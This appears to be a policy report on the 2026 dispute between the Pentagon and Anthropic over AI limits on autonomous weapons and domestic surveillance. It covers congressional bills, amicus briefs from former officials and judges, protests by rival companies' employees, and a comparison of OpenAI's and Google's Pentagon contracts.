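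That bill was the obvious place to put rules on military AI, because Congress passes one nearly every year. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its version on 10 June. Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that the version's rules on military AI mostly follow a bill Coons and Reed had introduced two days earlier, and include substantial parts of Kelly and Subramanyam's bill. The Republican majority accepted these rules into the base text, the draft the committee works from.

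Slotkin had expected her own bill to go into that draft. "Base text means there's [bipartisan] agreement," she said in NOTUS's *Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon’s Use of AI*. There was agreement, but on weaker limits than hers:

| | Autonomous weapons | Surveillance of Americans | Nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's two restrictions | No fully autonomous weapons | No mass surveillance | Not covered |
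| Slotkin's bill | No lethal strike without human authorization | No mass surveillance using AI | No use of AI to launch or detonate |
| Gillibrand's bill | No offensive fully autonomous weapons | No mass surveillance using AI | No use of AI to target or launch |
| Senate committee's text | Allowed, with "appropriate levels of human judgment" | Less specific protections than in the other Democratic bills | No use of AI for the decision to launch or detonate |

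The phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" comes from the Pentagon's existing directive, which never clearly defined it. The Senate text would also require that operators be able to supervise a weapon, stop it and take manual control. The system would have to record how it selected targets, and the Pentagon would have to test it under realistic conditions and log failures and near misses. But a weapon could meet all these conditions and still choose and attack a target without a human decision, which Anthropic had refused to allow. Liang writes that the committee largely endorsed lethal autonomous weapons and urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the new technology.

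The Senate text would still matter because Trump ordered the directive rewritten. If Congress writes the human judgment requirement into law, a new directive could not drop it. Some Republicans were also comfortable with the general idea. In late May, Vance told Air Force Academy graduates to be "jealous and selfish" about their role as decision makers in war.

The Senate text has a bigger gap on surveillance. It is vaguest about purchased data on Americans, which appears to have been a sticking point in the February talks. The House bill also defers more to the Pentagon on autonomous weapons. It would require the Pentagon to update the directive and consider many of the same issues, but would let it decide most of them.

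### A limit on designating American companies

Whitesides's amendment to the House defense bill, H.R. 8800, would rewrite § 3252 to make it harder for a defense secretary to designate another American supplier, which the bills on weapons and surveillance would not prevent. Before excluding an American supplier, the Pentagon would have to notify it, give it an unclassified summary of the reasons and allow it 30 days to respond. The Pentagon would also have to tell Congress which other options it had considered and why they would not work.

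The amendment would also limit the reasons officials could use to exclude a supplier. Under the text published by the House Armed Services Committee (2026), they could not exclude an American supplier for "declining to renegotiate any right under, or any term or condition of," a government contract, or for turning down a contract on the terms an official proposed. This is almost exactly what happened to Anthropic. In an emergency, the Pentagon could act first and give notice within three days, but it still could not punish a supplier for such a refusal.

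The amendment would leave two ways around it. A future secretary could claim, as the government's lawyers did about Anthropic, that he no longer trusted a supplier that had refused his terms. He could also use a different statute, § 4713, as Hegseth still could have, because the amendment changes only § 3252.

Liccardo's attempt to protect suppliers failed on a party-line vote in March. By June, Whitesides's version was part of a package of amendments with many Republican proposals. Committees usually group amendments like this when neither party objects to them, so at least some Republicans were probably willing to limit the power Hegseth had used, as long as they did not have to vote on Anthropic by name. The House Armed Services Committee approved the whole bill by 44 votes to 12 on 4 June, MeriTalk reports.

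The full House later passed its defense bill, although it is not certain that Whitesides's provision survived. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that the Senate bill was still in committee by mid-October. A week later, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, was still urging lawmakers to include strong limits. For any limits on the power Trump's defense secretary had used to become law, the two chambers would have to agree on a single text and Trump would have to sign it.

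## What did former military leaders, security officials and judges argue?

Many retired officers, former security officials and former judges also opposed the ban. Several had run a military service or an intelligence agency, and Leon Panetta had held Hegseth's job. They knew how the government normally uses its national security powers, but they would not be held responsible if Claude failed during an operation.

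The critics included Paul Nakasone, a retired general whom Trump had appointed in 2018 to lead the National Security Agency and US Cyber Command. He told a conference in California on 2 March that "this is not a supply chain risk." Axios' *Not a supply chain risk* (2026) also reports his warning that designating a single American AI company could undo decades of Pentagon work to build trust in Silicon Valley. Nakasone was defending a competitor, since he sat on the board of OpenAI, which had just won a deal for classified systems. His position on surveillance was closer to the Pentagon's than to Amodei's. He wanted surveillance to comply with the Fourth Amendment, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act and presidential orders, all of which already applied.

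Jack Shanahan, a retired three-star general, had directed Project Maven, the program Google left in 2018, so he knew how a supplier's refusal could harm the military. He still sympathized with Anthropic in the week the talks broke down. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s Feud With Pentagon Mushrooms Into Broader Battle* quotes him as saying that no large language model "in its current form" should be considered for fully autonomous lethal weapons. His experience supports Amodei's judgment of the technology, but it does not settle whether a supplier should be able to write that judgment into a contract.

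### The letter of 5 March

On 5 March, 35 people wrote to the Republican and Democratic leaders of the House and Senate Armed Services Committees. Foundation for American Innovation's *Defense and AI Leaders on Pentagon’s Attack on Anthropic* (2026) lists eight retired generals and admirals among the signatories, including Michael Hayden, who led the CIA under George W. Bush. Former Navy secretaries Richard Danzig and Carlos Del Toro and former Air Force secretary Whitten Peters also signed. Section 3252 gives its power to the service secretaries as well as the defense secretary, so Del Toro had held it when he ran the Navy, which he did until January 2025. But more than half of the signatories had not held a military or security post. Most of these came from think tanks, advocacy groups and business, and one led a teachers' union.

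The signatories argued that supply chain designations exist to keep out foreign adversaries, such as "companies beholden to Beijing or Moscow." Using one to penalize an American company for keeping its safeguards was, they wrote, a "category error." They expected other companies to conclude that a government contract carried a risk of "existential retaliation." They also thought the ban would weaken the United States in its AI race with its adversaries, and that coercing a company this way raised First Amendment concerns.

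The letter called the designation "threatened," and Gizmodo was still reporting that Hegseth had sent no formal notice, but Anthropic had received the formal designations the day before. One of them rested on § 4713, which the signatories did not mention. Their reading fits § 3252 much better, because § 4713 is not limited to adversaries. Their objection that thousands of contractors and partners would have to cut ties with Anthropic applied to Hegseth's announcement, not to the formal designations.

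The signatories supported both of Anthropic's restrictions. They called a prohibition on fully autonomous weapons "consistent with the laws of armed conflict," which does not mean that those laws require it. They based the mass surveillance prohibition on the Fourth Amendment and a human rights treaty. They also conceded that Congress needed to close loopholes, which supports Amodei's view that current law is not enough.

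They asked Congress to pass laws on AI in domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, investigate how the administration had treated Anthropic, and consider reserving supply chain designations for foreign threats. On legislation, they were closer to Emil Michael's position than one might expect. They wrote that Congress should define the red lines, not "a contract dispute between a military department and a private company." In April, Small Wars Journal (2026) similarly criticized "regulation by contract," which it said left rules for war to a company's board and "its founder's conscience." The article accepted that Anthropic's critics were right to raise national security.

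The letter left open who should decide until Congress acts. Michael wanted the military alone to decide, while six Democratic senators suggested later that month that its suppliers should also have a say. That question is about who has authority over policy, so a retired admiral's experience doesn't settle it. In June, the House and Senate committees that had received the letter approved measures resembling parts of its request, though nothing suggests that the letter prompted them.

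### Former service secretaries and retired officers

Within days of Anthropic's lawsuit, 22 former service secretaries and senior officers filed an amicus brief in California. Newsday (2026) reports that they included Hayden, former secretaries of the Army, Navy and Air Force, and Thad Allen, the Coast Guard admiral who led the government's response to Hurricane Katrina. They accused Hegseth of using his office for "retribution against a private company that has displeased the leadership." On 12 March they asked to file an amicus brief in the D.C. Circuit too.

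Their main argument was that a "military grounded in the rule of law is weakened, not strengthened," when the government acts without a legal basis (quoted in Lima-Strong and Hendrix, 2026, *Breaking Down Amicus Briefs in Anthropic’s Fight with the Pentagon*). Former commanders are well placed to make this argument because they had to give orders that others would trust to be lawful. But it holds only if Hegseth exceeded his powers, and generals have no special expertise on that question.

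The group also warned that the military would lose a good tool. Many military systems included Claude, and the officers feared that "sudden uncertainty" about it could disrupt planning and endanger soldiers during operations. Experts told Washington Technology that replacing Anthropic's software would take months for each use (*Private sector, former military leaders urge Congress intervene in Pentagon-Anthropic dispute*, 2026).

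The six-month phase-out reduced this danger, and the Pentagon would also have lost Claude if it had simply stopped buying it. The designation added a real burden because other contractors had to remove Claude from their military work. But government lawyers could answer that a supplier too unreliable for the Pentagon was just as unreliable inside another company's product.

The officers also warned that suppliers would trust the Pentagon less. They thought the designation put at risk "the long-term viability of critical public-private partnerships" with technology companies, and therefore the military's access to the best equipment. Michael could reply that several large companies had accepted the Pentagon's terms since the break with Anthropic, though they might have done so out of fear rather than trust.

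The military also needs to be able to trust its suppliers. Robert Dees, a retired major general who had led a joint US-Israeli missile defense task force, stressed the danger of depending on a supplier, writing in *A retired general's warning* (Dees, 2026) that America cannot fight an AI arms race with technology it does not control. A commander could worry about losing Claude through a decision by either Hegseth or Amodei. This concern could justify finding several suppliers or building AI within the government, without treating Anthropic as a security risk.

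When the group filed again on 22 April, the D.C. Circuit's docket listed only the former service secretaries, not the retired officers. MLex's *Former US military secretaries say designating Anthropic risk weakens military* (2026) summarizes their argument, which now stressed public confidence that the law governs the military. Retired officers had some reason to be careful, because Hegseth's Pentagon had tried to punish Senator Mark Kelly, a retired Navy captain, for his public statements. Still, 73 former service secretaries and retired military leaders, joined by a veterans' group, filed a brief supporting Kelly, according to States United Democracy Center's *Former Service Secretaries, Retired Senior Military Leaders, Veterans Group Urge Court*.

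### Former national security officials and the charge of pretext

The former senior national security officials made the harsher accusation that the security concern was a pretext. The law firm Farella Braun + Martel and a Yale Law School clinic filed the officials' briefs in California on 13 March and in the D.C. Circuit on 16 March, according to the firm's *Farella Files Amicus Briefs Defending Anthropic*. The signatories included Donald Ayer, a former deputy attorney general, and Paul Rosenzweig, a former Homeland Security official who had also signed the letter of 5 March. John Bellinger, a former top lawyer at the State Department, had joined them by April.

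They argued that the law requires officials to assess a risk before excluding a supplier, but that Hegseth chose the penalty first. Society for the Rule of Law's *Amicus Brief in Anthropic PBC vs. Department of War* (2026) quotes them describing this as "sentence first, verdict afterwards," a line from *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*. The dates support their argument, since Michael wrote the memo justifying the designation three days after Hegseth announced it.

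The officials' April brief, quoted in Society for the Rule of Law's *Amicus Brief in Anthropic PBC vs. Department of War, D.C. Circuit* (2026), is blunter: "This is punishment, not agency process." It cites a 2019 Supreme Court decision about the census. The first Trump administration had said it wanted to ask about citizenship to enforce voting rights law, and the Court found that explanation contrived. The former officials wanted the D.C. Circuit to treat Hegseth's explanation the same way.

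The former officials' experience is most useful here, because people who have worked on security decisions know how a serious one is documented. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Notifies Lawmakers Anthropic Is a Supply-Chain Risk* reports that Hegseth told Congress his finding was "based in part on a risk analysis" and on advice from senior staff, and that no milder measure was reasonably available. An official can also announce a decision too early and still believe in it. The dispute over Claude's use in an operation had given officials a reason to worry before any of them wrote a memo.

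Michael's memo relied on Anthropic's conduct in the talks and on general facts about AI, not on secret intelligence about the company, so it matters less here that current officials see intelligence that former ones do not. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described the government's record as "slim."

The former officials also argued that the government had violated the Constitution by punishing Anthropic for its speech. They relied as well on the ban on bills of attainder, which are laws that punish a particular person or company without a trial. This second argument was weak, because the ban appears among the Constitution's limits on legislatures and courts have generally applied it to legislation, not to decisions by a cabinet secretary. In March the officials had called the designation part of a "concerted campaign of pretextual retaliations" by the administration.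 Such a pattern can be evidence of motive, but it cannot show what Hegseth believed about Anthropic.

### Leon Panetta and the question of party

Leon Panetta led the CIA and then the Pentagon under Barack Obama. On 22 April he and the Institute for Security and Technology, a California think tank, filed a 34-page brief asking the D.C. Circuit to side with Anthropic against the § 4713 designation. As defense secretary, Panetta had held the responsibility that Hegseth's defenders said outsiders lacked. But he left the Pentagon in 2013, long before the military used large language models, so his experience is more relevant to how a secretary should use his powers than to how far to trust Claude.

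Panetta is a Democrat, and the three former service secretaries who signed the letter had served under Bill Clinton or Joe Biden. The national security officials are harder to dismiss as Trump's political opponents. Just Security's *List of Amici Curiae* (2025) shows that Ayer held senior Justice Department posts from 1986 to 1990, under Ronald Reagan and George H. W. Bush, and that Bellinger served throughout George W. Bush's presidency. The letter also had signatories on the right, including Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman from Utah, and Mark Montgomery, a retired admiral at the hawkish Foundation for Defense of Democracies.

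But former officials who served Republican presidents are not necessarily typical of Republicans in 2026. Ayer was already a regular critic of the administration, and in February 2025 he had joined a group of 22 Republican former officials and legal experts in opposing Trump's offer to pay federal employees to resign, according to State Democracy Defenders Fund's *Prominent Republican Legal Experts and Former Officials Back Federal Employees* (2025). People also choose whether to sign briefs, so the number of signers is weak evidence of what most retired officers thought. The Change Research poll is better evidence of opinion among people close to the military, and it found that voters from military families favored Anthropic by a much narrower margin than these briefs might suggest.

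### The 149 former judges

On 17 March, 149 former federal and state judges filed a brief in the D.C. Circuit with the Democracy Defenders Fund, a group that often challenges Trump's policies in court. Their central argument was that there is no "national security" exception to the ordinary rules of judicial review (Gibson Dunn, 2026). The judges had been appointed by presidents and governors of both parties. Gregg Costa, a former federal appeals judge, led the Gibson Dunn team that wrote the brief.

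In a second brief in April, the former judges argued that courts should defer to the executive's judgments about facts but not to its interpretation of the law, as MLex's *Former US judges say designation of Anthropic as risk goes against law* (2026) explains. On this view, the Pentagon deserves deference on whether Claude might fail in combat, but not on whether Congress meant "supply chain risk" to include a disagreement over contract terms. The judges thought the term clearly could not cover such a disagreement.

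This distinction partly answers the best argument against all these critics, which is that current officials are responsible for military risk. O'Neill wrote that decisions about war must stay with "constitutionally accountable officials." If Claude refused a task and soldiers died, Hegseth would have to explain himself to Congress and Trump to the public, but Panetta, Hayden, the former judges and Amodei would not. That is a good reason to let Hegseth be more cautious than his predecessors would have been. But Congress limited how he may act on that caution, and he is also accountable for respecting those limits.

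The judges also denied that they wanted to choose the military's suppliers. They wrote that Anthropic was asking only "that it not be punished on its way out the door" (Gold, *Former judges side with Anthropic*). Government lawyers wrote the same day that Anthropic wanted "to force the government to continue to use its products." The judges' argument was stronger, since Anthropic had already accepted that the Pentagon could choose another supplier.

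The judges' distinction between fact and law is hard to apply here. If § 4713 covers anyone who might manipulate a system, whether Anthropic would do so is a factual prediction, and under the judges' own rule a court should be slow to overrule Hegseth on it. Two Trump appointees on the D.C. Circuit panel, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, leaned this way at the hearing in May. According to Bloomberg, they suggested that AI's unpredictability and the government's loss of trust in Anthropic were reason enough to see a risk. Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box." The third member, Karen LeCraft Henderson, a George H. W. Bush appointee, strongly disagreed and later dissented when the court upheld the designation.

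## How did rival AI companies and their employees respond?

Hundreds of employees at Google and OpenAI publicly supported Anthropic's two restrictions, and some sided with the company in court. Both companies kept selling to the Pentagon. Sam Altman said OpenAI had the same limits as Anthropic, then announced a contract for classified work on the night of the ban. Two months later, Google also signed a contract for classified work, on the same day that hundreds of its employees asked it to refuse.

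### Jeff Dean's posts

Jeff Dean, chief scientist at Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, was among the first senior people at a rival company to side with Anthropic. AIDIRECTORY's *Google DeepMind scientist backs Anthropic limits in Pentagon dispute* dates his posts on X to 25 February, the day after Hegseth's ultimatum and two days before the ban.

Jeff Dean of Google agreed with Boaz Barak, a Harvard professor, who had written that government use of AI for mass surveillance of Americans was "the last thing I want." Dean added that mass surveillance violates the Fourth Amendment's ban on unreasonable searches, chills free expression, and invites misuse. He also recalled an older pledge on autonomous weapons and shared an open letter from seven years before, according to Telecom Live's *Google AI scientist Jeff Dean may have just agreed*. He posted as an individual and did not commit Google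 to anything.

Dean's claim about the Fourth Amendment supports Anthropic's case less than it seems to. If mass surveillance is always unconstitutional, a contract limited to lawful uses already forbids it, which is roughly what the Pentagon's spokesman said. Amodei worried that much of it is legal. Axios' *AI's mass surveillance problem* (2026) supports him, reporting that few laws limit what the government can do with AI. In *What the Impasse Between the Defense Department and Anthropic Implies*, the Cornell law professor Michael Dorf argues that mass surveillance may already violate the Fourth Amendment, but that Anthropic still had sound reasons to want an explicit exception. Such a term would apply whether or not a court agreed with Dean.

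### "We Will Not Be Divided"

The best-known employee letter, "We Will Not Be Divided," circulated at Google and OpenAI in the last days before Hegseth's deadline. The signers asked both companies' leaders to "stand together" and keep refusing to let the Pentagon use their models for mass surveillance of Americans or killing people without human oversight. They accused the Pentagon of trying to divide the companies through "fear that the other will give in," in a passage quoted by the blogger Reece (2026).

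Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) reported more than 200 signatures on an open letter by Google and OpenAI employees on 27 February. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* soon reported over 450, almost 400 of them from Google. All the signatories were verified current employees, and about half gave their names. The organizers worked for neither company and said they had no ties to any AI developer, political party or advocacy group. Nolan's *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* (2026) reported nearly 900 signatures by 10 March, and TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* later put the number at nearly a thousand.

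The signers were right that a company refusing alone would lose the business to a rival, whereas the Pentagon would have had few alternatives if every leading developer refused. But xAI had already agreed that week to supply classified systems, so even if Google and OpenAI had refused, the Pentagon could have replaced Claude with xAI's Grok, though officials considered Grok inferior.

More than 100 people working on AI at Google sent Dean a letter asking for the same two limits on Gemini, Google's main AI model, according to a New York Times report cited by The Decoder. Dean already agreed with much of the letter but could not set the company's military policy alone. HCAMag's *Tech sector rallies against Pentagon demands for AI weapons use* reports that workers at Amazon, Microsoft and other companies joined similar campaigns, some of which also criticized the supply chain risk designation.

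### The employees' amicus brief

On 9 March, hours after Anthropic sued, a group of OpenAI and Google employees filed an amicus brief in California. Pascal's *When the People Building the Models Ask the Court to Hit Pause* lists 37 signers, 19 from OpenAI and 18 from Google. They included Dean; Edward Grefenstette, a research director at Google DeepMind; and Alexander Irpan, a researcher there who published an essay explaining why he signed. Lawyers from the Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, represented the group.

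They signed as individuals, and neither employer joined them. Altman did not sign either, although he had publicly opposed the government's decision to blacklist Anthropic, Newswav reports.

The employees argued to the court that punishing a leading American developer would hurt the country's "industrial and scientific competitiveness" and make people in the industry afraid to discuss the risks of AI openly. If the Pentagon disliked Anthropic's terms, they wrote, it could have canceled the contract and bought from another developer. That would have sent business to their own employers, which were two of the most likely replacements.

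They also defended the two restrictions. *OpenAI and Google Workers File Amicus Brief in Support of Anthropic* (Zeff, 2026) reports that they described limits set by developers as a safeguard where the law provides none. On weapons, they warned that current models can fail in unfamiliar conditions and cannot reliably tell combatants from civilians. Their experience is most relevant to this part of the brief, and they had no special expertise in procurement law. Their warning agrees with the judgment of Jack Shanahan, the retired general who had run Project Maven.

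The employees filed in the D.C. Circuit on 13 March, again in a personal capacity. *OpenAI, Google Workers Back Anthropic In DOD Usage Feud* (Briseño, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Google employees returned to the California court in June to warn about lethal weapons operating without human oversight.

### OpenAI's deal on the night of the ban

On 27 February, Altman told OpenAI's staff in a memo that the company would draw the same red lines as Anthropic. He told CNBC that he did not "personally think the Pentagon should be threatening DPA against these companies," referring to the Defense Production Act. That night he announced that OpenAI would supply the Pentagon's classified systems.

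OpenAI explained the decision the next day in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). The company said it would not allow its technology to be used for mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons or high-stakes automated decisions, such as those in a "social credit" system. It claimed the agreement had more guardrails than any earlier one for classified AI, including Anthropic's.

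OpenAI also said it had wanted to calm the conflict. It had asked the Pentagon to offer every AI developer the same terms and to try to settle with Anthropic, and had told the government that Anthropic should not be designated a supply chain risk. Although OpenAI gained a contract from Anthropic's exclusion, it shared its employees' position on the designation.

Amodei called Altman's public statements "straight up lies." In *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon* (Nolan, 2026), Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the Wharton School's Accountable AI Lab, said the other developers should have "closed ranks" with Anthropic but had let the administration "play them off against one another," a tactic the employees' letter had warned about.

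Claude reached the top of Apple's App Store for the first time, which suggested that some people were switching from ChatGPT in protest. On 2 March, Altman wrote to employees that OpenAI "shouldn't have rushed" to announce the deal the previous Friday. The company had been trying to avoid a worse outcome, he wrote, "but I think it just looked opportunistic and sloppy."

By then Altman had approached Emil Michael to rework the contract. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that they had agreed on new language but had not formally signed it. The new language would bar the Pentagon from intentionally using OpenAI's system for domestic surveillance of Americans, including deliberately tracking them with purchased personal data. The original contract had mentioned only "private information," which might not have covered location records or browsing histories that anyone can buy.

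A Pentagon official told Axios the change showed that the dispute "was never about 'mass surveillance' in the first place." But the person who described the final hours of the Anthropic talks had said Michael wanted permission to use this kind of purchased data. If that account is right, the Pentagon refused Anthropic a limit that it accepted from OpenAI within days. The official blamed Anthropic's "personal vendettas" for the difference, but the wording of OpenAI's contract suggests another explanation.

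### OpenAI's terms and the two restrictions

The comparison below uses the clauses OpenAI published on 28 February and 2 March. The company has not released the whole agreement.

| | Anthropic's terms | OpenAI's published terms |
|---|---|---|
| General permission | Lawful uses, except the two restrictions | "All lawful purposes" |
| Autonomous weapons | No fully autonomous weapons | No independent control of autonomous weapons where law or Pentagon policy requires human control |
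| Surveillance of Americans | No mass surveillance, even if lawful | No "unconstrained monitoring" of private information and no intentional domestic surveillance, "consistent with applicable laws" |
| Purchased data | Not for mass surveillance | Not for "deliberate" tracking or monitoring |
| Pentagon intelligence agencies | May use Claude for lawful foreign intelligence | Need a new agreement |
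| Technical control | No way to alter a model already installed in military systems | Runs only in the cloud, with safety filters that OpenAI controls |

OpenAI's weapons clause is clearly weaker. *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* (Howard and Versweyveld, 2026), published by the AI company Answer.AI, points out that the clause applies only "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control." The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons does not require a human decision before every attack, so a weapon could satisfy the directive, and apparently the contract, while doing something Anthropic would have forbidden.

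The contract also cites the version of that directive dated 25 January 2023. OpenAI says the citation holds the Pentagon to today's standards even if its policies change. Katrina Mulligan, who leads the company's national security partnerships, said OpenAI had meant the law in force "at the time the contract is signed."

Howard and Versweyveld think the published wording does not achieve this. The sentence with the date describes a testing requirement in the directive but does not include a guarantee that the requirement will survive if the Pentagon rewrites the directive. Companies that want to freeze the law for the length of a contract normally use an explicit clause, but OpenAI published no such clause. Howard and Versweyveld also cite a 1911 Supreme Court case in which a railroad had promised a couple free travel for life. After Congress banned free passes, the Court held that the railroad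 could not honor its promise.

The railroad case is less convincing here. It shows that a contract cannot authorize what Congress later forbids, but OpenAI wanted to keep forbidding something the Pentagon might later allow. A buyer can agree to give up a lawful use of a product, as the Pentagon had agreed with Anthropic in 2025, without limiting Congress's power to change the law. The argument from the contract's wording doesn't depend on this case.

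Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar at George Washington University, is more cautious. She writes in *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (Washington Technology, 2026) that the date gives OpenAI's reading "limited support" and that the answer depends on language the company has not published. The question became practical on 5 June, when Trump ordered the Pentagon to rewrite the directive.

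The surveillance terms come closer to Anthropic's, especially after the amendment. Charlie Bullock, a senior research fellow at the Institute for Law & AI, had criticized the original contract for doing little more than permitting all lawful purposes. He called the new wording "a significant improvement" on surveillance but noted that it did nothing about autonomous weapons.

But *Military AI Policy by Contract* (Tillipman, 2026) draws attention to the word "intentionally." An analyst could use the system for a broad intelligence search that produces detailed information about Americans as a by-product. Because the contract does not define domestic surveillance, the Pentagon could then say that it had not intended any. Senator Elizabeth Warren asked Altman about the same gap.

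Tillipman also thinks that "consistent with applicable laws" leaves the question to legal authorities that the Pentagon interprets. Anthropic had wanted a prohibition that would hold even when the government considered a use lawful. That difference is probably why the Pentagon could accept OpenAI's surveillance clause. Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use* similarly argues that the existing laws have wide loopholes and that the Pentagon can change many of its own rules.

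Critics also objected to a reference to Executive Order 12333, which governs much American intelligence gathering. Mike Masnick, founder of the technology blog Techdirt, wrote that the National Security Agency uses the order to collect Americans' communications from lines outside the country. According to TechYes, an OpenAI spokesperson answered that the Pentagon had not asked for help with such collection and that the agreement did not permit it. The company's later assurance about intelligence agencies is a better answer, because it means the National Security Agency could not use the system at all under this agreement. However, that assurance would not stop another part of the Pentagon from buying data on Americans.

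Some of the sharpest criticism came from inside OpenAI. Leo Gao, a researcher who later signed the amicus brief, described the original terms as "all lawful use" followed by "window dressing." Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, agreed.

### What could OpenAI refuse?

OpenAI says it could end the agreement if the Pentagon broke its terms. Tillipman thinks the published clauses have some legal value even where they only repeat existing law. OpenAI usually could not sue over a violation of other people's Fourth Amendment rights, but it could claim that the Pentagon had breached the contract.

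This remedy would probably come too late. A company must first learn what happened inside a classified system, and by then the surveillance or attack has already taken place. Under ordinary procurement rules, a contractor must usually keep working during a dispute and seek money afterward. OpenAI may have signed a more flexible kind of agreement, in which the parties write their own rules for disputes, but it has not said whether it did. Ending the contract might not work either. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that the administration would use government powers to keep Claude if Anthropic tried to withdraw it before the military had a replacement.

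OpenAI relies more on what it calls its "safety stack," the training, filters and monitoring it applies to its models. The model runs on cloud servers, and OpenAI says it has "full discretion" over these protections and can update the programs that detect forbidden uses. OpenAI employees with security clearances also help the government use the system. Tillipman thinks the safety stack may be the most meaningful protection in the agreement, because a filter can stop a request before anyone acts on it.

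OpenAI also argues that a cloud system cannot power a fully autonomous weapon, because such a weapon would need a model on board. That is a real obstacle for a drone that has lost its data link, but less of one for a weapon that can stay connected, or for software that chooses targets in a command center and sends them to weapons elsewhere.

It is unclear which part of the contract would prevail if a filter blocked a lawful military request. OpenAI claims full discretion, but the Pentagon has permission to use the models for all lawful purposes. The Pentagon would have grounds to object, because Hegseth told officials in a January memorandum to use models "free from usage policy constraints" that might limit lawful military applications. Altman told employees at a staff meeting, "You do not get to make operational decisions," though he hoped that OpenAI's models would be good enough for the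 government to tolerate the company "even if our safety stack annoys them."

By OpenAI's own account, it has more control over a working military system than Anthropic had, because it can update the filters on a model it runs remotely, while Anthropic could not change an installed copy of Claude from outside. Tillipman suggests that the Pentagon accepted the deal because it removed the risk of a supplier disabling the model. That explanation fits the contract's wording better than OpenAI's description of its safety stack.

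OpenAI's claim that it had more guardrails than Anthropic is also doubtful. The blogger Zvi writes in *A Tale of Three Contracts* that Claude Gov had refusals, monitoring programs and Anthropic engineers to help with deployment, and that the contract explicitly prohibited some uses. However, the California court later found that Anthropic could not directly see how the Pentagon used Claude. OpenAI may therefore be better able to notice a forbidden use, though Anthropic had a clearer right to object to one.

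### xAI and Google

Elon Musk's xAI agreed to supply classified systems in the week of Hegseth's ultimatum, before the ban and before OpenAI. xAI has not published the terms, and Musk doesn't seem to have said publicly whether the agreement had any limits. Altman told his staff that at least one developer, which he assumed would be xAI, would tell the Pentagon, "We'll do whatever you want." The remark shows why Altman thought OpenAI had limited room to bargain, but it is a competitor's prediction, not evidence of what xAI signed.

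Google took longer. According to The Next Web, Bloomberg reported in April that the company had dropped out of a $100 million Pentagon drone swarm contest in February after an internal ethics review. Google was evidently willing to turn down a particular weapons project, but it was also negotiating to provide Gemini for classified work in general.

On Monday, 27 April, more than 560 Google employees published a letter asking chief executive Sundar Pichai to refuse classified military work. They went further than the February letter. Tech Newsday's *Google signs Pentagon AI deal despite internal employee opposition* (2026) quotes their concern about "inhumane or extremely harmful" uses, including autonomous weapons and mass surveillance but going "beyond" them. Anthropic had wanted to keep doing classified military work, with two exceptions.

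Google signed at 4 p.m. the same day, according to a person cited in Bloomberg Government's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). The company amended an existing contract to let the Pentagon connect its own software to Google's models. News reports the next day said the Pentagon could use the models for "any lawful government purpose."

Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal* reports that a Google spokesperson said AI should not be used for mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight." The Next Web describes the contract's language on these two subjects as advisory and says the government can ask Google to adjust its safety settings. Android Authority's *Google is back in the defense business* (2026) says Google reportedly has no veto over how the Pentagon uses the models. If so, Google stated a principle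 similar to Dean's without obtaining a right to enforce it. These accounts rely largely on people familiar with the contract, since Google has not released it.

On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements for classified networks with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Reflection, a startup that develops open AI models. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) reports that it added Oracle a few hours later. Anthropic was not on the list. DW reports that the Pentagon described the permitted purpose as "lawful operational use." Several of the listed companies were Anthropic's investors or suppliers, and Microsoft had supported Anthropic in court.

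By July SpaceX had absorbed xAI. That month, *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026), from Senator Warren's office, complained that the Pentagon had released no meaningful information about contractual guardrails. As of December, the agreements still appear to be in force. Outsiders can examine some of OpenAI's terms but cannot tell whether the other companies obtained similar terms, better ones or none.

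### What staff pressure achieved

The clearest change was OpenAI's amendment, which Altman asked for within three days of the original announcement. Tillipman attributes it to public backlash, including the employees' letter and the boycott by ChatGPT users. The effects of the letter and the boycott cannot be separated. Aidan McLaughlin, a research scientist at OpenAI, had written publicly that he did not think "this deal was worth it." Other employees wanted independent lawyers to read the full contract and report to concerned staff, but OpenAI does not seem to have announced such a review.

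Caitlin Kalinowski, who had led OpenAI's hardware and robotics work since November 2024, resigned over the contract. She said domestic surveillance without judicial oversight and weapons that kill without human approval were "lines that deserved more deliberation than they got." Nolan reported on 10 March that OpenAI had lost at least one employee over the dispute, with no sign then of a wider walkout.

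Google's employees achieved less than they had in 2018, when protests and several resignations helped persuade the company not to renew its work on Project Maven. This time, the letter to Pichai had about a thousand signatures by early May, but the Pentagon deal went ahead. *Google Defends Pentagon AI Deal After Employee Protest* (Miller, 2026) reports that Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, defended the contract to staff.

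One reason may be that Google made it harder for employees to organize. A person interviewed by Fortune (2026) said that after the Maven protests, the company closed many internal mailing lists and a social network for employees. Google also had more competitors for military work than in 2018. OpenAI and xAI had already signed, so if Google had refused, it would have lost business and the Pentagon would still have had AI. A Google DeepMind researcher told Fortune that some colleagues still felt the contract clashed with the laboratory's values.

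## How did contractors, trade groups and investors react, and did the harm they feared come?

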